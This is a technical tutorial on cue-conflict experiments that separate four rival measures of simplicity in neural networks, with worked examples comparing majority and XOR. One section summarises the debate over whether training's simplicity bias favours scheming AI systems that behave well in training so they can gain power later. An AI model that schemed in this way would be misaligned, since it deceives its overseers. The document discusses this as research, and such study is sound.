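# Designing cue-conflict experiments that separate rival measures of complexity

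## Cue-conflict experiments and why most cannot say what "simple" means

A cue-conflict experiment tests which property of its input a neural network uses to make a decision. An experimenter trains the network on examples where two properties, such as the colour and the shape of an object, both predict the correct label every time, and then tests it on examples where the two disagree. Usually the network follows one property and largely ignores the other. Researchers usually describe the property it follows as the simpler one, and they call the tendency to follow it simplicity bias.

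Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, complained that the notion of simplicity "remains vague" and proposed a precise definition. Other researchers have proposed their own, and the literature now has at least four. In most published experiments, the property the network follows is simpler under all four definitions, so the result fits each of them equally well.

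### The basic design

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training nudges those numbers, step by step, until the network's answers match the labels on a set of examples. A cue is a rule that maps an input to a label by using one property of the input. "Answer 1 for red and 2 for blue" is a cue, and so is "answer 1 for squares and 2 for triangles". Two colours and two shapes make a grid of four kinds of image:

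| | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | training, label 1 | test only |
| Blue | test only | training, label 2 |

The network trains only on red squares and blue triangles. This is called the diagonal training set, after its place in the grid, and it contains only inputs on which the competing cues give the same label. A network that has learned only colour or only shape gets a perfect score on it.

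The off-diagonal test uses the two remaining cells, where the cues give different labels. A network that follows colour answers 1 to a red triangle and 2 to a blue square, and a network that follows shape gives the reverse. Neither is a mistake, because both rules fit the training data. The test needs both cells because a network could have learned "answer 1 if the object is red or square", which also fits the training data perfectly. That network would answer 1 to everything off the diagonal, so if it were tested only on red triangles, it would look as if it followed colour. Adoption is the degree to which the off-diagonal answers follow a given cue. For example, a network that gives the colour answer on 95 of 100 such images, spread evenly over both cells, has adopted colour almost completely.

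In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) modelled the design on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to see how flexibly a person can change the rule for sorting cards. In their introductory example, size, shape and colour all predict the label in training, and the network is then shown a small blue triangle. An answer of 1 means the network used size, 2 means it used shape, and 3 means it used colour.

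One precaution when interpreting the results is to equalise the cues' predictivity, or how often each gives the correct training label. If colour were right 99 per cent of the time and shape only 90, a network that relied on colour might do so only because it was the more reliable cue.

The other is the single-cue control, a run in which only one cue predicts the label. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) used one in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*. They generated black-and-white images in three classes. Each class had its own pixel pattern (evenly spread, clustered in the centre or clustered in the corner) and its own combination of three small symbols, plus signs and crosses. A network trained on the symbols alone classified new images with 100 per cent accuracy. A network trained on images with both cues scored 96 per cent when only the pixel pattern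 was present and 33 per cent, which is chance level, when only the symbols were. They also ran a conflict test in which 23 per cent of the images carried the pattern of a wrong class. The network scored about 76 per cent, close to the 77 per cent expected if it used only the pattern. Without the symbols-only run, these results could also mean that the network was too small to learn the symbols.

They suggest that this happens because the symbols are more complex, defining complexity as the number of training steps the network needs to learn a cue. When each cue was trained alone, the network took an average of 849 passes through the data to learn the symbols and 95 to learn the pattern. An experimenter can measure this before the two cues compete, so the explanation makes a real prediction. It doesn't explain why one cue is slower to learn than another, and the other measures of simplicity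 are attempts to explain this.

### Four measures of simplicity

In plain terms, the four are these:

- Linearity is how well a weighted sum of the raw input values, compared with a threshold, reproduces the cue.
- Decodability is how easily a simple probe, itself a small classifier, reads the cue from the network's internal activations before the network has trained on the task.
- Description length is the number of bits needed to state the cue in a fixed coding language.
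- Sensitivity is how many single changes to an input, one bit or pixel or word at a time, flip the cue's output, averaged over inputs.

Each measure has its own line of research. Shah and colleagues use a version of linearity, counting how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using a given cue. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that when two cues predict the label equally well, the one that was easier to decode before training comes to dominate the trained network's internal activations.

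Description length comes with a theory of learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as a compressor that minimizes the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to encode whatever the rule fails to predict in each example. With little data, this total favors a short rule even if it is inaccurate. With more data, it can favor a longer rule that predicts better. On a diagonal training set, both cues predict every label correctly, so the totals differ only in the length of the rule, and the network should learn the shorter cue however many examples there are.

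Sensitivity comes from the study of Boolean functions, rules that turn a string of bits into a yes or no. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) informally describes a function as complex if changing any one of many bits can change its value, and as simple if only a few bits matter.

The four measures describe different kinds of object. Linearity and sensitivity depend on the rule and the inputs. Decodability also depends on the network's architecture and random starting parameters, so the same cue can score differently in two networks. Description length depends on the coding language, and a language with a word for "triangle" gives some rules very short descriptions.

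### Why colour against shape cannot decide between them

Colour is simpler than shape if "simple" means linear. The sum of all the pixels' red values minus the sum of their blue values is positive for red objects and negative for blue ones. No such sum can separate squares from triangles once they vary in position and size, because a sum that has to work at every position can do no better than count the pixels an object covers, and a large triangle can cover as many as a small square. Shah and colleagues use a similar example, distinguishing white swans from bears, where a nearly linear colour rule does well except on polar bears and a shape rule has to be nonlinear.

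Hermann and Lampinen measured decodability directly by probing AlexNet, an image-recognition network, before training. They could read colour perfectly from its last convolutional layer, and shape less well. Scimeca and colleagues used the size of the smallest network that could learn a cue as a stand-in for description length, and found that colour needed far fewer parameters than shape.

Colour is a less sensitive cue than shape, though the margin is narrower and more conditional than on the other measures. On a coarse three-by-three grid, a square fills nine cells and a right-angled triangle fills six. Changing two cells is enough to make either shape look more like the other, but turning a red square mostly blue takes five changes, and a red triangle four. On clean images, no single change flips either cue, so both have a sensitivity of zero. With a little noise, some images are one change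 away from flipping on shape but still several changes away on colour.

Suppose a network trains on the diagonal and adopts colour. The hypothesis that linearity drives the choice predicts this, as do the decodability hypothesis and the other two. The result is equally probable under all four, so it cannot support one over another, however many times the experiment is repeated with new random seeds. The four candidate causes are confounded because they vary together on this pair.

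This is easy to miss because researchers often treat the measures as one thing. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), for example, cites Shah and colleagues' work on linear boundaries alongside studies of sensitivity as research on "simplicity biases" in general. Grouping the measures is partly justified, because mathematicians have shown that sensitivity measures on Boolean functions are polynomially related to several other notions of complexity, including the depth of the decision tree that computes the function. Roughly, if one is very large, the others cannot stay very small. But two measures related in this way can still disagree about which of two rules is simpler, and only that ranking matters in a cue-conflict experiment.

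### What hangs on the choice of measure

One argument about advanced AI depends on simplicity. It concerns schemers, AI systems that behave well during training as a strategy for gaining power later. *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of a 2023 report by Carlsmith, sets out the argument: almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to behave well in training, so training can select whichever such goal is simplest, while a genuinely well-behaved system needs one of a few specific goals that may be complicated. If training favours simple goals, schemers have an advantage. Carlsmith insists on specifying the sense of "simple", and distinguishes the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as a program from the number of parameters the network uses for it. Both are close to description length. Carlsmith also thinks the advantage may be tiny. Suppose a system already has 2^50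 concepts in its world model, any of which could become its goal. An efficient code can specify any one with 50 bits, and at one parameter per bit that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that "simplicity" is highly ambiguous, and use a different measure. They argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that it could now succeed. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, describe low sensitivity as the counterpart of that preference for networks that read sequences, but warn that their results do not by themselves carry over to real-world generalisation. So "training favours simple goals" may help schemers if "simple" means short, but hurt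 them if it means insensitive to changes in input. Nobody in this exchange has measured an actual goal on either scale, and the dispute remains open. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, suggest that a preference for motivations that take few parameters might favour scheming or the direct pursuit of reward, while a preference for fast computation might favour a patchwork of narrow drives. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that such conclusions depend on which space of possibilities one counts over. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates the chance that training instils undesirable long-term goals as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the system's inductive biases (the preferences that decide between solutions when the data do not) and on where people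 deploy it.

### Pairs that pull the measures apart

An experiment can separate the measures by using a dissociating pair, which is a pair of cues that at least two of the measures rank in opposite order. Such pairs are easy to build from bit strings. For example, the first cue can be the majority of a block of fifteen bits, which is 1 if more than half of them are 1. The second can be the XOR of two named bits outside the block, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. Majority is simpler by linearity, since adding up the bits and comparing the total with a threshold computes it exactly, while no weighted sum computes XOR. XOR is simpler by average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes that flip the cue, averaged over all strings. That number is exactly two for XOR on any input and averages a little above three for majority. A researcher who measures simplicity by linearity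 must therefore predict that the learner will follow majority, while one who uses average sensitivity must predict XOR.

If networks adopt majority, sensitivity predicted the wrong cue, so low sensitivity alone is not enough to predict which cue a network will choose. If they adopt XOR, the same is true of linearity. These conclusions hold only if networks learn each cue in the single-cue controls. A network that cannot learn XOR within its training budget will adopt majority by default, so its choice does not test the two measures against each other.

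A wrong prediction is strong evidence against a measure as a complete account of cue choice, but the measure may still be relevant. Sensitivity, for example, might push networks towards XOR while another factor pushes them more strongly towards the other cue. A correct prediction is weaker evidence for a measure, because every other measure that favoured the same cue was also correct.

A single measure of complexity can fail to predict what a network learns. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, are biased towards low sensitivity when their parameters are random. For long enough inputs, such a network has some strings on which changing any single bit leaves the output the same. FIRST, the rule that returns the first bit of the input, has no such strings, because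 flipping that bit always flips the answer. The theory therefore implies that transformers should effectively be unable to learn FIRST, yet they learned it at practical input lengths. FIRST is linear and about as short as a rule can be, but the test cannot show that either property explains the result. It included no rival cue, so it is evidence about what transformers can learn, not about what they would prefer.

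To compare measures on preference, it helps to write down which cue each measure favours in each pair before training starts. This list is the pair's prediction pattern. With four measures and no ties, there are sixteen possible patterns, or eight ignoring the order of the cues. All four measures agree in one of these eight, which is the pattern for colour against shape. In the other seven, the measures disagree.

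## How to score a cue on linearity, decodability, description length and sensitivity

To write down a prediction pattern, an experimenter has to score both cues on all four measures before the cues compete in training. Each measure has several estimators, which can give the same cue very different scores. The experimenter should therefore also choose the estimators in advance, to avoid picking whichever ones fit the result.

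Majority and XOR are again the examples. Each input is a string of seventeen bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Majority uses the first fifteen bits and XOR uses the last two.

### Linearity

The most direct score for linearity is the accuracy of the best linear classifier, meaning the largest share of inputs on which any linear rule agrees with the cue. Majority scores 100 per cent and XOR scores 75. The rule "answer 1 if the last two bits add up to at least 1" is right on 00, 01 and 10 and wrong on 11. No linear rule does better, even using the first fifteen bits. Fixing those bits only shifts the threshold, and any linear rule on the last two bits gets at least one of their four combinations wrong.

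Linear regression fits a weighted sum of the input bits to the cue's output by least squares, and the score is the share of the variance that the sum explains. XOR scores zero. Its output is 1 half the time whether its first bit is 0 or 1, and the same is true of its second bit, so neither bit alone carries any information about the answer and the best-fitting sum is a constant. Even majority scores only 66 per cent, because a sum that climbs steadily with the number of ones cannot match a rule that jumps from 0 to 1.

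XOR can score as three-quarters linear or not linear at all, depending on the estimator. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) state in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* that linear functions cannot approximate parity, the XOR of a whole string, beyond chance level. That is true of fitted sums, but on two bits a threshold brings the accuracy up to 75 per cent. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear classifier, misses this 75 per cent solution and ends up near 50 per cent, because it minimises a smooth loss that on XOR is lowest when every weight is zero.

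Accuracy also needs a baseline. The AND of two bits is 0 on three-quarters of inputs, so a classifier that always answers 0 scores 75 per cent on it. Cues that output 0 and 1 equally often avoid this problem.

The number of linear pieces in the boundary, which Shah and colleagues use, distinguishes cues that have the same linear-classifier accuracy. Majority needs one piece. XOR needs two, because the sum of its bits can be 0, 1 or 2 and the answer is 1 only when the sum is 1. Three-bit parity needs three, yet the best linear classifier is right 75 per cent of the time on both parity and XOR. For a cue too complicated to analyse by hand, an experimenter can train networks with one hidden layer of increasing width and record the narrowest that fits, but the score then depends on how well training went.

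### Decodability

To measure decodability, the experimenter freezes the network before training it on the task, with its parameters either random or pretrained. A linear probe is then trained on some of the inputs to predict the cue from the activations at a chosen layer. The score is the probe's accuracy on the remaining inputs. If the parameters are random, the experimenter should average the score over several initializations.

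The probing inputs have to come from the whole grid, with the two cues uncorrelated. On the diagonal training set both cues give the same labels, so a probe meant for XOR could score 100 per cent by decoding majority instead.

A cue can be decodable from the hidden units of an untrained network even when it is not a linear function of the input. For example, no linear rule on the raw bits computes XOR, but the hidden units compute random nonlinear functions of those bits, and with enough of them some weighted sum of their outputs reproduces XOR.

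Probe accuracy is a crude measure, as Voita and Titov (2020) found in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a pretrained language network, and another to predict a tag they had assigned to each word at random. At the lowest layer, accuracy was 93.7 per cent on parts of speech and 96.3 per cent on the random tags, because the probe had enough capacity to memorise the random assignment.

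Voita and Titov propose scoring the probe by code length, the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block takes log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Both parties then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction takes almost none. They retrain after every block until all the labels have been sent. The block boundaries fall at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 per cent of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time.

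A cue has a short code if the probe can learn it from a few examples and a long code if the probe has to memorise it. At ELMo's lowest layer, the real tags took 173 kilobits to encode and the random tags took 302. One layer up, they took 96 and 515 kilobits, while the accuracies were much closer together, at 97.5 and 91.9 per cent. Code length also stayed about the same across ten probe settings.

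Voita and Titov checked the block-by-block code against a second, variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. It treats each weight as a distribution, and weights whose exact values hardly matter take few bits because the sender can state them imprecisely. The code's length is the divergence between the learned distribution of the weights and a prior agreed in advance, plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels. The two codes gave consistent results, and the block-by-block code is easier to run because it needs only an ordinary probe and repeated training.

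### Description length in a fixed language

For a rule on bits, the obvious description is a Boolean formula, and the score is the length of the shortest formula that computes the rule. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, list the shortest formulas for every two-bit rule in three small languages. Counting the operators in some of them gives this table, where NAND is AND followed by NOT, and NOR is OR followed by NOT:

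| Rule | NAND only | NOT, AND, OR, NOR | NOT, OR, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| OR | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 5 | 3 | 1 |

XOR is longer than AND in two of the languages and shorter in the third. If an experimenter set AND against XOR, switching to the third language would reverse the prediction.

The length of a formula also depends on the form it is allowed to take. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the standard Quine-McCluskey algorithm to reduce a rule to an OR of ANDs, then counts the operations. In that form, XOR takes two terms and the majority of fifteen bits takes 6,435, one for each way of choosing eight bits. A majority formula that can nest its operators freely is far shorter.

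The experimenter can also compress the rule's truth table. This means listing the outputs in numerical order of the inputs and applying a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which scans the string and counts the chunks it cannot copy from earlier in the string. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) uses the 1976 version as its main measure. The table for XOR of the last two bits is 0110 repeated 32,768 times, so it compresses to a very short string. The table for majority has no such repeat, so its compressed form is longer.

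Compressing the truth table avoids choosing operators, but it requires choosing an order for the rows. Valle-Pérez and colleagues report that the order has a negligible effect as long as it is simple. With the rows in random order, neither table would compress. The method also misses some structure. For example, the digits of π have a short description, but Lempel-Ziv can't find it. The method works only for short inputs, because the table for a rule on forty bits has about a trillion rows.

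A third option uses small Turing machines, minimal models of a computer. Researchers run huge numbers of them and count an output as simple if many machines produce it. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* that the existing tables of results cover only small binary objects. The largest blocks they use are four by four, enough for the truth table of a four-bit rule. Anything larger has to be split into blocks, and the estimate then depends on where it is split.

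### How much the choice of language matters

Four bits allow 65,536 different rules. According to Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), a language with nine operators can express every rule in at most eight symbols, while a language with only OR and NOT needs up to thirty-five. Carcassi and Szymanik measured how hard each rule was for small networks to learn and compared that with formula length in 358 languages. The rank correlation was positive in every language but ranged from 0.22 to 0.77. A researcher could therefore make description length look like a good or a poor predictor of learning just by choosing the operators.

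Choosing the language with the highest correlation would undermine the test, which is supposed to distinguish description length from linearity. The correlation dropped sharply in languages that have XOR or its negation as an operator. Carcassi and Szymanik connect this drop to linearity, since these operators give short formulas to rules that are not linearly separable, and such rules are hard for networks. Leaving the operators out to improve the fit would make description length follow linearity.

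A rule's description length depends on the language it is written in, and the invariance theorem doesn't solve this problem for a cue-conflict experiment, which compares two short, fixed rules. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. By the theorem, switching from one universal programming language to another changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object, but the constant can be large. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that the choice of language stops mattering as sequences get longer and longer, but that for a single given sequence the gap between two languages "can be literally anything".

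An experimenter can report the length in several languages and prefer pairs whose ranking is the same in all of them. Majority and XOR are such a pair, since XOR is shorter in all 358 of Carcassi and Szymanik's languages. Majority depends on all fifteen of its bits, so any formula for it must include each one, and joining them takes at least fourteen two-input operators. XOR needs at most seven operators in any of the languages, and the worst case is a language with only OR and NOT or only AND and NOT.

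The difference in description length still disappears in a language with an operator for "more than half of the bits from position i to position j", because each cue then takes one operator and two positions. A claim that one cue has a shorter description should come with a list of the languages in which it holds.

### Description length relative to a learner

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* treats any complexity measure as a description language, so at most 2^k rules can have a length of k bits or less.

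That 2026 paper gives the parameter count as one example, since a network stored with b bits per parameter has a length of b times the number of parameters. The size of the smallest network that fits a cue is therefore a kind of description length, and Scimeca and colleagues used it that way. But the description language is then an architecture, and the experimenter finds the smallest network by training. A cue therefore also scores badly if a small network could represent it but training fails to find the solution.

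Prequential code length goes further and drops the explicit description altogether. It uses Voita and Titov's block-by-block code, but the learner is now the whole network and it sees the raw inputs. Write loss(i) for the cost in bits of label i, under a network trained on the examples before it. Sending N labels costs

loss(1) + loss(2) + … + loss(N).

At the end the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network at no further cost. The message has therefore conveyed the labels and the trained network together. If the receiver had owned the final network from the start, each label would have cost only that network's average loss, the final loss. Subtracting this from every term leaves the part of the message that went on the network:

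[loss(1) − final loss] + [loss(2) − final loss] + … + [loss(N) − final loss].

Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's description length from a graph of loss against the number of training examples. Their estimate is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

When a cue has no noise, the final loss is close to zero, so the score is nearly the whole area under the loss curve. Suppose a network predicts at chance on its first 40 examples of majority, with a loss of one bit per label, and is right from then on. Majority then scores 40 bits. If the same network predicts at chance for 600 examples before it learns XOR, XOR scores 600 bits. In this invented example, XOR's description length is 15 times majority's, although XOR has the shorter formula in all 358 languages.

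Retraining after every example would take too long, so researchers retrain at a few dataset sizes, spaced increasingly far apart. Marty and colleagues start from new random parameters each time. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses forty blocks and starts each network from the previous one's parameters. Both cues in a pair should get the same treatment, with several random orderings of the data, because order can change the total description length considerably when there are few examples.

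Subtracting the final loss can give the hardest cue the same score as the simplest. If a network never learns XOR, its learning curve stays flat at one bit per label and its final loss is also one bit, so the area between them is zero. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem. They found negative values for three of 99 networks trained on an image dataset, and all three had barely fitted their training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the network's loss on test data, which makes the quantity computable for any amount of data but doesn't solve the problem of a flat curve.

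Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, offer a better way to compare cues. They fix a tolerance in advance, such as 0.05 bits per label, and add up only the loss above it. If the network never learns a cue, that cue's total keeps growing with the data. They were addressing the related problem that ordinary code length can rank two options differently at different dataset sizes. In their example, the label is the parity of some of the input bits. One learner is given a noisy copy of the label and the other is given the raw bits. The noisy copy gives the shorter code at first, but the raw bits give the shorter code once there are enough examples to solve for the parity exactly.

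Whether the area is a description length is less settled. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the subtraction a heuristic and uses the result as a crude estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, the area is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters, in a code that gives short descriptions to parameters that the same training procedure often produces on those inputs. The proof requires the trained network to give the true labels at least as much probability as they would get from an observer who knows the inputs, the final parameters and how the training procedure behaves.

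This theorem isn't useful for noiseless cues. When the inputs determine the labels, the observer is certain of the labels, so the theorem requires the network to be certain too, with a loss of exactly zero. Even if the network achieved this, the description length in the bound would be zero, because the parameters can't add any information about the labels. Most cue-conflict experiments use noiseless cues, so the area is best read as the number of bits a learner loses while it is still learning.

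### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a rule f at an input x is

s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which flipping bit i of x changes f(x).

Average sensitivity is the mean of s(f, x) over all inputs, and maximum sensitivity is the largest value of s(f, x). *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* divides the average by the length of the string, which gives the probability that flipping a random bit changes the answer. This helps when comparing strings of different lengths but doesn't affect how two cues on the same strings compare.

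XOR has a sensitivity of 2 at every input. Majority has a sensitivity of 8 when the string contains seven or eight ones, because flipping any of the eight bits in the majority reverses the result. For every other string, no single flip changes the result, so the sensitivity is 0. About 39.3 per cent of strings have seven or eight ones, which makes majority's average sensitivity 8 × 0.393, or about 3.14. Its median is 0, because the other 61 per cent of strings have a sensitivity of 0. Ranking the cues by median instead of average sensitivity would therefore put XOR above majority.

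The average and maximum sensitivity of a function can differ widely. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* points out that the sensitivity of OR at the all-zeros string equals the length of the string, while its average sensitivity is close to zero because almost every string contains several ones. The OR of fifteen bits is therefore far simpler than two-bit XOR by average sensitivity but far more complex by maximum sensitivity (15 against 2), so an experimenter should report both.

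For long strings, one has to estimate sensitivity by sampling. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* uses 10,000 random strings, which would estimate the average sensitivity of majority to within about 0.04. Sampling is much less reliable for the maximum. If the maximum occurs only at the all-zeros string, which is one of 32,768 settings of fifteen bits, a sample of 10,000 would miss it about three times in four.

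Average sensitivity also depends on which inputs the experimenter uses. Suppose half of the fifteen-bit blocks lean towards 1 and half towards 0, and each bit has an 80 per cent chance of matching its block's lean. Near-even splits between 0s and 1s become rare, and the average sensitivity of majority falls from 3.14 to 0.14. XOR stays at 2, so it becomes the more sensitive rule.

Text needs a different definition, because a word has thousands of possible replacements and most of them produce nonsense. Hahn and colleagues replace the count of flips with a variance. They choose a set P of positions in a text x, resample the words there from what could plausibly appear in that context, and measure how much the output varies:

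s(f, x, P) = the variance of f over texts that agree with x outside P.

When the outputs are −1 and +1 and the bits are random, each position contributes 1 if flipping it changes the answer and 0 if not, so the total equals the original count. For a rule that labels film reviews as positive or negative, they resampled one adjective in the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The surrounding words made only positive replacements likely, so the sensitivity was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" ranged from "bleak" to "beautiful", and the sensitivity was 0.58.

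Changing a whole phrase sometimes reverses the label when changing any one word would not. Block sensitivity accounts for this by dividing the text into non-overlapping groups of words and adding up the groups' sensitivities, using the division with the highest total. To estimate it, Hahn and colleagues drew ten replacements per group from a language model and used a second trained model in place of the true labelling rule. A cue-conflict experiment can skip the second model if its cue is an explicit rule, such as whether a given word is present, but its estimates still depend on the language model. Hahn and colleagues' estimates rose slightly when they trained the language model further on text from the task.

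### What each score depends on

The estimators differ in what an experimenter has to fix before computing them:

| Estimator | Depends on the rule and… | Majority | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces in the boundary | nothing else | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum sensitivity | nothing else | 8 | 2 |
| Terms in an OR of ANDs | the language | 6,435 | 2 |
| Lempel-Ziv length of the truth table | the order of the rows | longer | shorter |
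| Best linear classifier | the inputs | 100% | 75% |
| Variance explained by regression | the inputs | 66% | 0% |
| Average sensitivity | the inputs | 3.14 | 2 |
| Probe accuracy or probe code length | the inputs and the learner | measured | measured |
| Smallest network that fits | the inputs and the learner | measured | measured |
| Prequential code length | the inputs and the learner | measured | measured |

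Scores that depend on the learner make the test circular. Prequential code length counts a cue as simple if the network learns it from few examples. If the network then adopts the cue with the shorter prequential code, this shows that it prefers the cue it learns faster when each is trained alone, as in Wolnitza and Dellen's experiment. Neither result explains why that cue was faster to learn, and the network's choice is not evidence that it prefers short rules.

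Pretraining also ties prequential length to decodability. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned structure from other data, which makes a complex rule easier to learn. If pretraining makes a cue easier to decode from the activations, the network needs fewer labelled examples to learn it, which shortens the prequential code. When the experimenter freezes the pretrained network and trains only a probe on top, the two scores come from the same calculation, so they can't make opposite predictions about a pair of cues.

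Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik regard ease of learning as more basic than formula length, which they treat as an approximation to it because formula length depends on a choice of primitives. They also report that largely the same quantifiers (words such as "most" and "at least four") were easier to learn for LSTMs and transformers, two quite different architectures, though they concede that no ordering can hold for every possible learner. Their argument is a good reason to trust ease of learning as a measurement, but using it to score cues is still circular, because a cue-conflict experiment is meant to explain what learners prefer.

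A practical approach is to use fixed-language length as the description-length score in the prediction pattern and record prequential length separately as a prediction from ease of learning. This takes little extra work, since running the single-cue controls at several dataset sizes produces the learning curves needed for prequential length. It also helps to measure those curves on a different architecture from the one under test. If an LSTM's learning curves predict which cue a transformer adopts, the prediction can't simply reflect a quirk of that transformer.

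## Pairs of rules on bit strings that rank differently on different measures

After fixing the estimators, an experimenter needs two rules that the scores rank in opposite orders. Generating many rules at random and keeping the pairs on which the scores disagree works badly, for reasons that depend on how the rules are sampled.

Two truth tables filled in by coin flips will nearly tie on every measure. On fifteen bits, a table has 32,768 entries, and changing one input bit changes the output half the time, so the average sensitivity is about 7.5 and almost always falls within 0.05 of that. The tables also don't compress, and no linear rule fits them well. Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for binary strings in general in *Beyond Typical Strings*. Nearly all strings of a given length are close to maximally complex, so a uniform sample misses the simple ones, where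 compression measures disagree most. They built a sampler that gives every complexity level equal weight, and it exposed disagreements that uniform sampling hides. It handles strings of several hundred bits, long enough for the truth table of an eight-bit rule.

Networks with random parameters compute simpler and more varied rules than coin flips do, but on those rules the measures rise and fall together. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* took 200,000 random transformers and LSTMs, recorded their outputs on all 128 strings of seven bits, and scored each resulting rule in four ways:

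- its sensitivity
- the size of the smallest OR of ANDs that computes it
- the entropy of its outputs, which is highest when 0 and 1 are equally common
- its critical sample ratio, the share of inputs on which some single-bit change flips the output.

The paper reports "significant correlation" between sensitivity and the other three measures, and shows it in scatter plots rather than coefficients. If two normally distributed scores had a correlation of 0.9, they would rank about one random pair in seven in opposite orders, and many of those pairs would be near-ties.

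Some of this correlation probably comes from lopsided rules. A network that outputs 0 for almost every string gets a low score on all four measures. Cues that output 0 and 1 equally often all have maximum entropy. The other three measures could well agree less on such cues. Even so, building a dissociating pair by hand is easier than searching for one.

### Five rules on fifteen bits

From here on, each input consists of two blocks of fifteen random bits, and each cue depends only on its own block. Adding bits that a rule ignores doesn't change the rule's sensitivity or how well a linear rule fits it, but it makes the description of XOR longer, because the description must now specify which two of the fifteen bits XOR uses.

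Description length here means the number of bits in a code that first specifies the kind of rule and then the particular rule of that kind. The first part is the same length for every kind, so the table leaves it out. A block has only one majority and one parity, so these rules need no further bits. Specifying one bit out of fifteen takes log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, and specifying one of the 105 pairs of bits takes 6.7.

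| Rule | Best linear classifier | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Degree | Bits to pick out the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named bit | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Majority of the block | 100% | 3.14 | 8 | 15 | 0 |
| XOR of two named bits | 75% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Parity of the block | 60.5% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Threshold rule with arbitrary weights | 100% | at most 3.14 | up to 15 | up to 15 | about 186 |

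Degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together in the polynomial that represents the rule. Decodability has no column because it depends on the network.

Majority has the same average sensitivity (3.14) and maximum sensitivity (8) as on the seventeen-bit strings, because its block is the same length. For a block of any odd length n, the average is n × C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹, because flipping a bit changes the majority only when the other bits split evenly. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* gives the maximum as the full length of the string, which is about twice the correct value, but the error doesn't affect how the maximum grows with length.

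A linear rule predicts parity correctly for 60.5 per cent of strings by answering "even" when a string has at least eight ones and "odd" otherwise. This works because, among strings with at least eight ones, those with an even number of ones outnumber the rest by 3,432, and among strings with fewer than eight, those with an odd number lead by the same amount. No other linear rule does better, and the advantage over chance shrinks as the block gets longer.

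A threshold rule is any rule that a linear classifier reproduces exactly, and majority is the case where all the weights are equal. *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions* (2020) proves that the number of different threshold rules on n bits approaches

2 × C(2ⁿ − 1, n)

as n grows. The logarithm of this number, which is the cost of picking out one rule, grows roughly as n². At fifteen bits it is about 186. This is probably somewhat too high, since the formula is exact only in the limit: at five bits it gives 339,822 rules, and there are really 94,572. A threshold rule that outputs 0 and 1 equally often is cheaper, at about 161 bits, because its behaviour when the last bit is 1 fixes its behaviour when the last bit is 0. Picking one out is therefore the same as picking any threshold rule on fourteen bits.

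### Linearity against sensitivity

Majority is simpler than the XOR of two named bits on linearity, but XOR is simpler on average sensitivity if the block is long enough. XOR's average sensitivity is 2 at any block length, while majority's grows roughly with the square root of the length. With five bits, majority's is only 1.88, so it is simpler than XOR on both measures. It rises to 2.19 with seven bits, just above XOR's, and to 8.04 with 101. These figures assume independent random bits. If most blocks have a clear majority of 0s or 1s, majority becomes less sensitive than XOR.

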